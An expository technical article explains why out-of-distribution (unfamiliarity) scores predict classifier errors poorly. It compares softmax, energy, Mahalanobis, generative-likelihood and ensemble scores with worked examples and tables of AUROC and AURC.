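# Why Unfamiliarity Scores Poorly Predict Where AI Models Fail

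## Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A machine-learning model learns a task from a finite set of examples and is then used on inputs that were not among them. Engineers who deploy such a model in a hospital or a vehicle often add a runtime monitor, a second component that checks each input or the model's internal signals and withholds answers that look unsafe. Many monitors assume that the model is reliable near its training data and unreliable away from it. These monitors compute an unfamiliarity score, which measures how unlike the training data an input appears to be, and raise an alarm when the score is high.

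Accuracy tends to fall as inputs drift away from the training data, but an input's resemblance to that data doesn't determine whether a particular model will answer it correctly. Estimating whether the answer is correct is a separate task, called error prediction or failure detection, and a score that is good at spotting unusual inputs can be bad at it.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The boundary between the two is often unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, in steps. One network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the originals to 80 per cent at a brightness factor of 2, 55 per cent at 3 and 38 per cent at 4. These figures don't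 show where a brightened photograph leaves the original distribution. By convention, researchers mostly count the held-out test images that came with the training set as in-distribution, and a second collection, which they pick or alter, as OOD.

Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels are still among the model's possible answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) gives as examples medical images from a different scanner, satellite pictures from another season, and animal breeds missing from the training set. Under new-class shift, the input belongs to a category that the model cannot name. The paper describes a classifier that can answer only "ape" or "bear", so any answer is wrong when the input is a meerkat or something even less related, such as a photograph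 of a house number.

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the true answer. A different network trained on the same data will probably have a different scope, but the in-distribution region stays the same because it depends only on the data.

### Four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the model's answer can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The image examples below come from Guérin and colleagues. The language examples are invented, but they use two classifiers from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). One sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The other sorts newsgroup posts by subject and was trained on 15 of 20 subjects.

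| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An unaltered photograph of a cat, labelled "cat". A glowing film review, marked positive. | An unaltered photograph of a frog, labelled as something else. A sarcastic film review, marked positive. |
| Unfamiliar input | The same cat, brightened until it is washed out, still labelled "cat". A glowing review of a toaster, marked positive. | A frog shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. A post on one of the five subjects left out of training. |

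The monitor's assumption holds when the model answers familiar inputs correctly (top left) and unfamiliar inputs incorrectly (bottom right). When the model answers an unfamiliar input correctly (bottom left), the monitor raises a needless alarm and withholds a good answer. When the model gets a familiar input wrong (top right), the monitor lets the error through, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety-critical system. Under new-class shift, the bottom-left cell is empty because the model has no right answer to give for an input from a new class. Errors on familiar inputs remain, and even a perfect novelty detector would miss them.

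The share of inputs in each cell depends on the model and the shift. A monitor that flagged every CIFAR-10 photograph at brightness factor 2 would discard about four right answers for each wrong answer it stopped, and would still pass the 6 per cent of originals that the network got wrong. At factor 4 the same policy looks much better, because most of the answers it discards are wrong. Errors on familiar inputs are not always rare, either. Hendrycks and Gimpel's film-review classifier got 11.9 per cent of its held-out reviews wrong.

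### One score, two labels

A monitor consists of a score and a threshold. A common score is the maximum softmax probability. Softmax, the last step of a typical classifier, turns raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest serves as the model's confidence in its answer. If the confidence falls below the threshold, the monitor withholds the answer. A stricter threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

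To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the cases backwards. Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier misread 1.69 per cent of its test images, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right more than 98 per cent of the time. The AUROC can also mislead when errors are this rare. The softmax score reached 0.97 on the digits, but its precision, the share of flagged digits that were misread, averaged only about 48 per cent across the possible thresholds.

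The definition of AUROC leaves open what counts as positive. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish an outlier label, which records whether the input came from outside the training distribution, from a failure label, which records whether the model answered wrongly. The AUROC formula is the same for both. Guérin and colleagues similarly treat OOD detection and error detection as two ways to evaluate the same monitor.

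The same score can perform quite differently at detecting errors and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On held-out film reviews, the softmax score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82. When Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed in product reviews, it separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.95. The newsgroup classifier showed the opposite pattern, with 0.89 for errors and 0.75 for unseen subjects. The gap was widest for a program that tagged parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, where the AUROC was 0.96 for errors but 0.61 for recognising words from weblogs, whose style is close to newswire. These were small classifiers, very different from current language models, and the figures do not carry over, but they show that performance on one task doesn't reliably predict performance on the other.

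Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found that a classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to whether an input is unusual. Their classifier judged electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) normal or abnormal. They resampled the test recordings at twice the classifier's expected rate, which made the signals look smoothed, and measured how well different scores distinguished altered segments from originals. Softmax confidence scored 0.38 and tended, if anything, to be higher for the altered segments. A novelty detector called Signal in the Noise, which models the recordings without using the classifier, scored 0.99.

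The softmax score does better when judged by how well it predicts errors. Bomatter and Gouk found that accuracy on unaltered recordings rose with softmax confidence, except at the very top of the range. The novelty score was of little use for predicting accuracy outside the 1 per cent of segments it rated most unusual. Excluding the 12 per cent of unaltered segments with the lowest softmax confidence raised accuracy on the rest from 80.5 to 83.8 per cent. Excluding the few segments that the novelty detector rejected raised it to 80.8 per cent.

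Then they mixed in the altered segments, one for each original. The classifier performed near chance on these, and overall accuracy fell to 67.5 per cent. Rejecting segments by softmax score recovered less than two points. The novelty detector rejected about half of all segments and brought accuracy back to 80.7 per cent, and using both scores brought it to 84.1 per cent.

Novelty detection succeeds here because unfamiliarity and error nearly coincide when a shift ruins the model. But 80.7 per cent is roughly the classifier's original accuracy on familiar recordings, so its ordinary mistakes remained. The benefit also depends on how much the shift reduces accuracy. In a second dataset, on dementia diagnosis, removing high frequencies from the signal reduced accuracy less, so acting on an alarm there discards more right answers.

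### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

An AUROC computed over errors doesn't measure how many errors the model makes. Some confidence scores require engineers to retrain the model. If retraining adds a few errors that are easy to spot, the AUROC rises even though the classifier gets worse, as in Jaeger and colleagues' hypothetical case involving their ape-and-bear classifier. Measures from selective prediction, in which a system answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold, account for both the number of errors and how the score ranks them.

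Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed summarising the trade-off between them by the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which they computed as a plain average. With n answers ranked from most to least confident,

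AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n,

where rₖ is the share of wrong answers among the k most confident. Lower is better.

Suppose a classifier gets four of six questions right (R) and two wrong (W), and a confidence score ranks its answers, from most to least confident, R R W R R W. A system that gives only its most confident answer has a coverage of 1/6 and a selective risk of 0. With two answers, the risk is still 0. The third answer is wrong, so the risk rises to 1/3. It falls to 1/4 and then 1/5 with the next two right answers, and rises to 2/6 with the last wrong one. The AURC is the average of the six risks, 0.186. The other rows of the table reorder the same six answers. The last column gives the AUROC for errors, the chance that a random wrong answer has lower confidence than a random right one.

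| Ranking | Risk at 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R W R R W | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.186 | 0.75 |
| R R R R W W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.089 | 1 |
| W W R R R R | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.650 | 0 |
| R R W W R R | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.261 | 0.5 |
| W R R R R W | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.436 | 0.5 |

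The classifier is equally accurate in every row, and at full coverage the risk is always 1/3, because a system that answers everything has no use for a ranking. The AURC nevertheless runs from 0.089 to 0.650. Even the perfect ranking in the second row does not reach zero, since at high coverage the system has to accept some errors however well it has ranked them. Two models with different accuracies therefore have different floors, and Geifman and colleagues subtract the floor when they want to judge the ranking by itself. (Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines and measure the area beneath, so their values differ a little from a plain average.)

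A decent ranking has a large effect on real data. Geifman and colleagues ranked 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, which span a hundred classes, by softmax confidence. Selective risk fell from about 0.29 at full coverage to about 0.06 at half coverage. A perfect ranking would have kept it at zero up to a coverage of 0.71.

The practical meaning of the average depends on which coverages matter. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when every target coverage is equally likely. Few operators choose their coverage that way, and the last two rows of the table show why the weighting matters. Both rankings have an AUROC no better than guessing, but one has a much worse AURC because it puts an error first. That error counts in full when it is the only answer, and it still raises the risk at every later step.

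In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) regard this extra weight on confident errors as a defect in AURC, which is still the most common measure of its kind. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors at each step by the total number of inputs instead of the number answered. Averaged over the six steps, AUGRC is 0.194 for both of the last two rows. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets. For a user who will act only on the few most confident answers, though, errors among those answers are the worst kind, and the weight AURC gives them seems about right.

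### How one baseline led to two fields

Jaeger and colleagues trace the idea of declining to answer when in doubt to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. For modern neural networks, Hendrycks and Gimpel presented error prediction and OOD detection as two related problems. They tested the same softmax baseline on both, across images, text and speech, and offered it for others to improve on.

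Much of the later work tried to beat it on one of the two tasks. Networks tend to give in-distribution images higher softmax scores than OOD images, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method designed to widen that gap. This goal did not take into account whether the network labelled the in-distribution images correctly.

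In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues described largely separate research fields that all said they aimed to catch a classifier's failures, but each used its own metrics and baselines. Research on misclassification tested scores almost entirely on familiar data, while research on OOD detection tested them almost entirely on new classes. Neither field did much testing under covariate shift, the one kind of unfamiliarity in which a model can still be right.

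In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define OOD detection as rejecting inputs from unseen classes and failure prediction as rejecting wrong answers on inputs from seen classes, so no input is a target of both. They found far fewer papers on failure prediction, although most inputs to a deployed system come from classes seen in training. They also found that many popular OOD detection methods made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, because they lowered the model's confidence in correct answers.

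Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, report that most research still treats the tasks separately. They propose giving a classifier two scores, each with its own threshold, and evaluating the pair together. Their joint measures pick the best pair of thresholds after the fact, so two scores can never look worse than one. A fairer test fixed the thresholds on one mixture of data and applied them to another. The pair reached an F1 (a balance of precision and recall, out of 100) of 26.0, a small gain over the 24.4 and 24.9 that the scores reached separately. Their evaluation also counts every accepted OOD input as an error, which is correct for new classes but would penalise a system for correctly identifying a cat in a brightened image.

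## What each unfamiliarity score measures

A monitor has no access to the distribution that produced the training data, so it has to estimate unfamiliarity from something it can compute. Most scores use the classifier's internal features, its outputs, a separate model of the inputs, or disagreement among several classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these tracks whether an input came from a different distribution, and that better tuning won't fix this. A network doesn't have to learn what distinguishes its classes from everything else in order to tell them apart from each other. Most of the paper's examples involve inputs from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, so a detector that fails to flag them misses errors as well as unfamiliar inputs.

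Many of the experiments use classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Some are convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, and others are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Both kinds turn an image x into a list of numbers, its features e(x), and the last layer turns these features into one raw output, or logit, for each class.

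### Distance in feature space

The best-known distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. To set it up, engineers run the training images through the network, record the features, and compute the mean μ_c of each class c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. The score for a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

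The inverse covariance gives more weight to displacements in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input two units from the mean along the first feature gets a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an input two units away along the second gets 2²/0.25 = 16. Two related scores are KNN, which uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example, and Mahalanobis++, which rescales all feature vectors to the same length before computing the distance.

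The Mahalanobis distance is large when an input produces unusual features, but an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95 per cent of test images correctly, but when they showed it dogs, the distance separated the dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats' because nothing in the training had rewarded the network for telling the two apart.

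To find out how much of the problem lies in the features themselves, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees labelled features from both the familiar and the foreign images, which no real monitor has. They reason that if even the oracle confuses the two sources, no feature-based score can separate them, so they count the amount by which its AUROC falls short of 1 as irreducible error. For the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet images (DINOv2 ViT-G/14), this error was still over 5 points on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the thousand familiar ones. The figure is better read as an estimate, because a linear oracle bounds only linear methods, and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't.

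The ordinary Mahalanobis distance fell well short of the oracle, mainly because it gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the shift. When Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for a given foreign dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But a selection tuned to ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. To choose the right directions, an engineer would need to know what kind of foreign input to expect.

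Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a different detector. The detector switches off parts of a network in turn, records how the internal representation of an input moves, and applies a Mahalanobis distance to the record. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with labels could use these records to tell familiar inputs from foreign ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels came close to matching it. But this information is not always present. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, the best detector had a mean AUROC of 0.531, and classifiers trained with labels reached only 0.543.

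A distance score measures how close an input is to the data used to fit it, as an accident in Balachandran's tests shows. On a collection of scanned documents with memos as the "foreign" class, the detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, and the data used to fit the distance included them, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from training and fitted everything again, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

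### Softmax confidence and energy

Output-based scores need only the logits z₁, …, z_K. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

and a low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. The energy score is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

and here a high value is the warning sign. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (9, 5, 4) both give a top probability of 0.976, but their energies are −5.02 and −9.02, so the energy score treats the second input as more familiar.

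Softmax confidence measures how strongly the model favors one known label over the others, and energy measures roughly how strongly the input activates any known label. Neither score includes a "none of these" option. An ordinary photograph can also be hard to label, for instance when it contains objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared such ImageNet photographs with images from ImageNet-OOD, output-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

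The opposite mistake occurs when an unfamiliar input resembles one known class much more than the others. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them completely overlapped its confidence on real trucks. Similarly, the output-based scores of large ImageNet classifiers did about as well as guessing at identifying pictures of striped textures as unfamiliar.

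Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of in-distribution inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Li and colleagues measured this share for 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD datasets. Monitors using the softmax score accepted 66.5 per cent of OOD images on average, and those using energy or either of two other output-based scores accepted over 60 per cent. The share varied greatly with model scale. On ImageNet-OOD, a monitor using the largest logit accepted 85 per cent of OOD images with the small ResNet-18 and 45 per cent with the largest DINOv2 model. Pretraining on varied images helps, presumably because the network learns features that it would not need for the thousand classes alone, but a monitor that accepts nearly half of OOD inputs is still a poor safeguard.

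They also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual threshold, output-based scores classed at least 95 per cent of sentence pairs taken from image captions as familiar. Not all of these misses are harmful, because the pairs have the same three labels as the training data and the model can still label them correctly.

### Likelihood under a generative model

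A generative model of the inputs looks like a more direct solution. Engineers train it on the training inputs without their labels, so that it learns a probability density p(x), and the monitor rejects inputs whose density is low. One common type, the normalising flow, transforms an input x into a simpler variable f(x) with a known density p_z. It computes

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

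where the last term corrects for the stretching or squeezing of space by the transformation. The score is then −log p(x).

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which include dogs, horses and trucks, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image on average. A monitor that rejected unlikely images would therefore have rejected CIFAR-10 images more readily than the unfamiliar house numbers.

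The same thing happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five flows made almost no difference. Images of a single colour scored best of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 images better than house numbers.

To explain the asymmetry, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the mean pixel values, which are similar in the two collections. The average advantage of a foreign distribution q over the training distribution p* is then about

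½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)],

where H is the curvature of the log-density and Σ_q and Σ_p* are the two covariance matrices. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 images. Summed over the pixels, their variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. The difference is negative, and so is the curvature near a peak, so their product is positive and the foreign images come out as more likely. The approximation is crude, and they worked it out only for a simplified flow, but it correctly predicts that turning images greyer raises their likelihood.

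A high-dimensional normal distribution is the simplest example of this effect. Its density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie in a shell some way out, so an input at the centre has a higher density than almost any real sample but looks like none of them. Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Li and colleagues object that the answer depends on which property one checks. A vector of zeros, for example, has a very unusual length for such a distribution but an ordinary coordinate average.

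Their main objection is to density itself, even when the model has learned it perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of the training data gives only p(x). In their example, familiar data come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data come from N(2, 1). The monitor models the familiar data as N(μ, 1) and treats a value as more unfamiliar the further it is from μ.

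Let X be a familiar value and Y a foreign one. The monitor ranks them correctly when |Y − μ| > |X − μ|, which is the same as (Y − X)(Y + X − 2μ) > 0. The two factors are independent normal variables, so the probability that they have the same sign, which is the AUROC, can be calculated exactly:

AUROC = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r), with q = Φ(√2) and r = Φ(√2(1 − μ)),

where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a. The table gives the result for several models. The misfit column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model is from the true distribution, here μ²/2. The last column repeats the calculation for foreign data centred on −2.

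| Model mean μ | Misfit | AUROC, foreign data N(2, 1) | AUROC, foreign data N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.919 |
| 0 (the true density) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| towards −∞ | infinite | 0.921 | 0.079 |

When the foreign data is centred on 2, a model centred on −1 detects it better than the perfect model does. The true density gives −2 and 2 the same unfamiliarity score, although a value of −2 almost never comes from the foreign source. Moving the model's centre, μ, to the left makes low values look familiar. In the limit, the monitor ranks inputs by value, with the highest as the most unfamiliar, which is the best possible ranking for this shift.

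This example shows that improving a density model need not improve detection. The badly fitting model scores higher here only because its error happens to help when the foreign data lie on this side. If they lie on the other side, the same model does no better than guessing, or far worse. The true density scores 0.855 either way, so it is the better choice for an engineer who doesn't know which way the data will shift.

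Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model of the features, with one normal distribution per class. When they gradually replaced its fitted covariance with an identity matrix, the density model fit familiar ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, the diffusion model could often restore them accurately, although it had never trained on that collection.

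### Disagreement among models

Several networks can fit the same training data and still differ elsewhere. An ensemble consists of M networks trained from different random starting points. A Bayesian network instead learns a probability distribution over its own parameters, called the posterior, and draws M samples from it. Either way, the monitor gets M lists of class probabilities p₁, …, p_M for each input and averages them into p̄. It then splits the total uncertainty, using the entropy H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k:

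H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + epistemic uncertainty.

The first term on the right is the members' average uncertainty. Researchers call it aleatoric and attribute it to ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The epistemic part is whatever remains, and it comes from disagreement among the members, which more data could in principle resolve. Here is the split for two members choosing between "cat" and "dog", in bits:

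| Probability of "cat" from each member | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The split is useful because it separates the first two rows, which have the same average prediction. An ambiguous but familiar image should produce the first row, and an input outside the members' shared experience should produce the second. But such an input can also produce the third row. If every member has learned to separate cats from dogs by features that foxes share with dogs, they will all agree that a fox is a dog.

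Nor is there only one way to turn disagreement into a number. Instead of the entropy difference, one can add up the variance of each class probability across members, which gives 0.32 for the second row. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, took the same network predictions and represented them either as a collection of equally weighted distributions or as a range of possible probabilities for each class. Neither representation was better regardless of the measure applied to it, and the choice affected OOD detection more clearly than selective prediction. (Semantic entropy, a measure for language models, applies entropy to the meanings of sampled answers.)

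Li and colleagues raise a more basic problem. As training data accumulate, the posterior narrows and its samples agree more. With unlimited data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but inputs unlike the training data would still exist. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified features as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary network.

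The demonstration may overstate the problem for larger systems. A linear layer with three classes has so few parameters that enough data will determine them, and the ensemble's members will then agree even on inputs far from the training data. Whole networks have far more freedom, so an ensemble of them could keep disagreeing on such inputs. But this isn't guaranteed, and adding more data of the familiar kind can make a disagreement score worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

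### Training on outliers

Since a classifier trained only on familiar classes lacks the information it needs, an obvious remedy is to show it some foreign inputs. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

L = (average loss on familiar inputs with their labels) + α × (average loss on outliers with a uniform target).

The uniform target gives every class the same probability, so the second term trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers. The factor α sets the weight of this term.

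Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outlier exposure, with α set to 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It reduced accuracy by more than 10 points under covariate shift, such as when photographs were blurred or noisy, or when pictures of the same classes came from other collections. The training had made the network less confident on inputs it could otherwise have classified correctly.

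Adding an explicit "something else" class has a related weakness. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This approach can work well when the likely unfamiliar objects are known in advance, as they might be on a factory line, but works much less well on a public road.

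### Different training, different results

Another hope is that detection will improve by itself as classifiers become more accurate. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* with 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They applied 21 detectors to each network and measured AUROC on eight foreign datasets. Earlier studies had often varied the architecture too, which made it hard to isolate the effect of training.

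Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2 per cent, the level of the original recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most networks in this range were adversarially trained, which makes them robust to deliberately altered images but somewhat less accurate. Above that level, the correlation was −0.082. Krumpl and colleagues describe the pattern as a rise followed by a fall, but a correlation this weak looks more like a plateau. The clearer result is that recipes which raise accuracy by blending training images, such as MixUp and CutMix, can compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so the scores for familiar and foreign images overlap more.

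The kind of foreign data accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and network accounted for another 21 per cent, far more than either did separately. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before computing the energy, had the best average rank, but it worked best with the original recipe and lost ground with many of the newer ones. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers of the network, lost less than 2 points on average from its score with the original recipe. An engineer who picks the winner of a published comparison and attaches it to a differently trained network may therefore get a mediocre detector. (GRAM was no guide to errors, however. On ImageNet images, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.50, against 0.85 for softmax confidence.)

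Some of this variation may be predictable. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured how tightly a network's features cluster by class and used those measurements to choose a shortlist of detectors, without any foreign data for that network. For networks whose architecture was not used to fit the selection rule, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the ideal choice was 55 to 80 per cent smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. This comparison somewhat favours the shortlist, because someone would still have to find the best detector on it.

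### Do the scores work on data that are far away?

Researchers who develop these scores can reasonably reply that near-OOD data differs from far-OOD data, and that many of the failures above involve near neighbours such as cats and dogs. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, defines near-OOD datasets as those with new classes only, and far-OOD datasets as those that also differ obviously in style or domain. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes detection as mature on far-OOD data but still weak on near-OOD data. If so, the scores could at least catch gross mistakes, such as a kitchen photograph sent to a chest X-ray classifier.

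Their own measurements only partly support this. The table gives the near and far AUROC of five scores on three ImageNet classifiers. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are vision transformers, and ASH removes or rescales some of the network's activations before computing the energy.

| Score | ResNet-50, near / far | ViT-B/16, near / far | Swin-T, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
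| Energy | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
| ASH | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 0.94 |

Far data are usually easier to detect, and Mahalanobis++ detects them well on all three networks. ASH is the best of the five scores on far data with ResNet-50, but it does about as well as guessing on both transformers. Mahalanobis++ is also less reliable than its AUROC suggests. It can miss a foreign image or raise a false alarm, and when either error rate is held at 5 per cent, the other is 20 to 25 per cent.

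A network can also become more confident as an input moves further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number t, it eventually stays within a single linear piece, and the gaps between the network's logits almost always grow in proportion to t. With two logits of 2t and t, the top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which rises from 0.73 at t = 1 to 0.99995 at t = 10.

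The theorem about high confidence far from the training data shows that an ordinary classifier doesn't always become less confident as inputs become stranger. Its practical importance for images is modest, for two reasons. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixels have a limited range, so real images can't move away from the data indefinitely. There are also remedies. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class will dominate the original ones far from the data. But a score can still fail on real images that aren't near the training classes, such as house numbers and striped textures.

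The reply also leaves the near cases unsolved, and they are still hard for current networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 mislabelled photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside the thousand classes. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The paper tests 21 detectors on eight classifiers, including the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of properly labelled images, the best combination still accepted 64.4 per cent of the mislabelled ones. These photographs belong to new classes, but they came through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, so scoring them as familiar is not entirely wrong.

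## Why even a perfect novelty detector misses errors

Real detectors often fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but even a perfect detector would miss some of the model's errors. It would flag every OOD input and no in-distribution input, so it would miss any error the model made on an in-distribution input. The share of errors it caught would depend only on the model and the mix of inputs.

### Recall, precision and AUROC of a perfect flag

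Let p be the share of inputs that are OOD, e_out the model's error rate on them, and e_in its error rate on in-distribution inputs. The overall error rate is

E = p·e_out + (1 − p)·e_in.

The detector's recall is the share of all errors that it flags:

recall = p·e_out / (p·e_out + (1 − p)·e_in).

Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that the model gets wrong, is simply e_out.

The AUROC takes one more step, because a yes-or-no flag gives many pairs of inputs the same score. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that if a tie counts as half a success, the AUROC is the average of recall and specificity. Specificity here is the share of right answers that the detector lets through, which is 1 − p(1 − e_out)/(1 − E). Substituting and simplifying gives

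AUROC = ½ + p(1 − p)(e_out − e_in) / (2E(1 − E)).

The last term is zero when the two error rates are equal. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 inputs, with p = 0.2 and e_in = 0.10.

| e_out | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers withheld | Recall | Precision | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60 | 80 | 140 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.12 | 24 | 80 | 176 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
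| 0.10 | 20 | 80 | 180 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 (new classes) | 200 | 80 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.86 |

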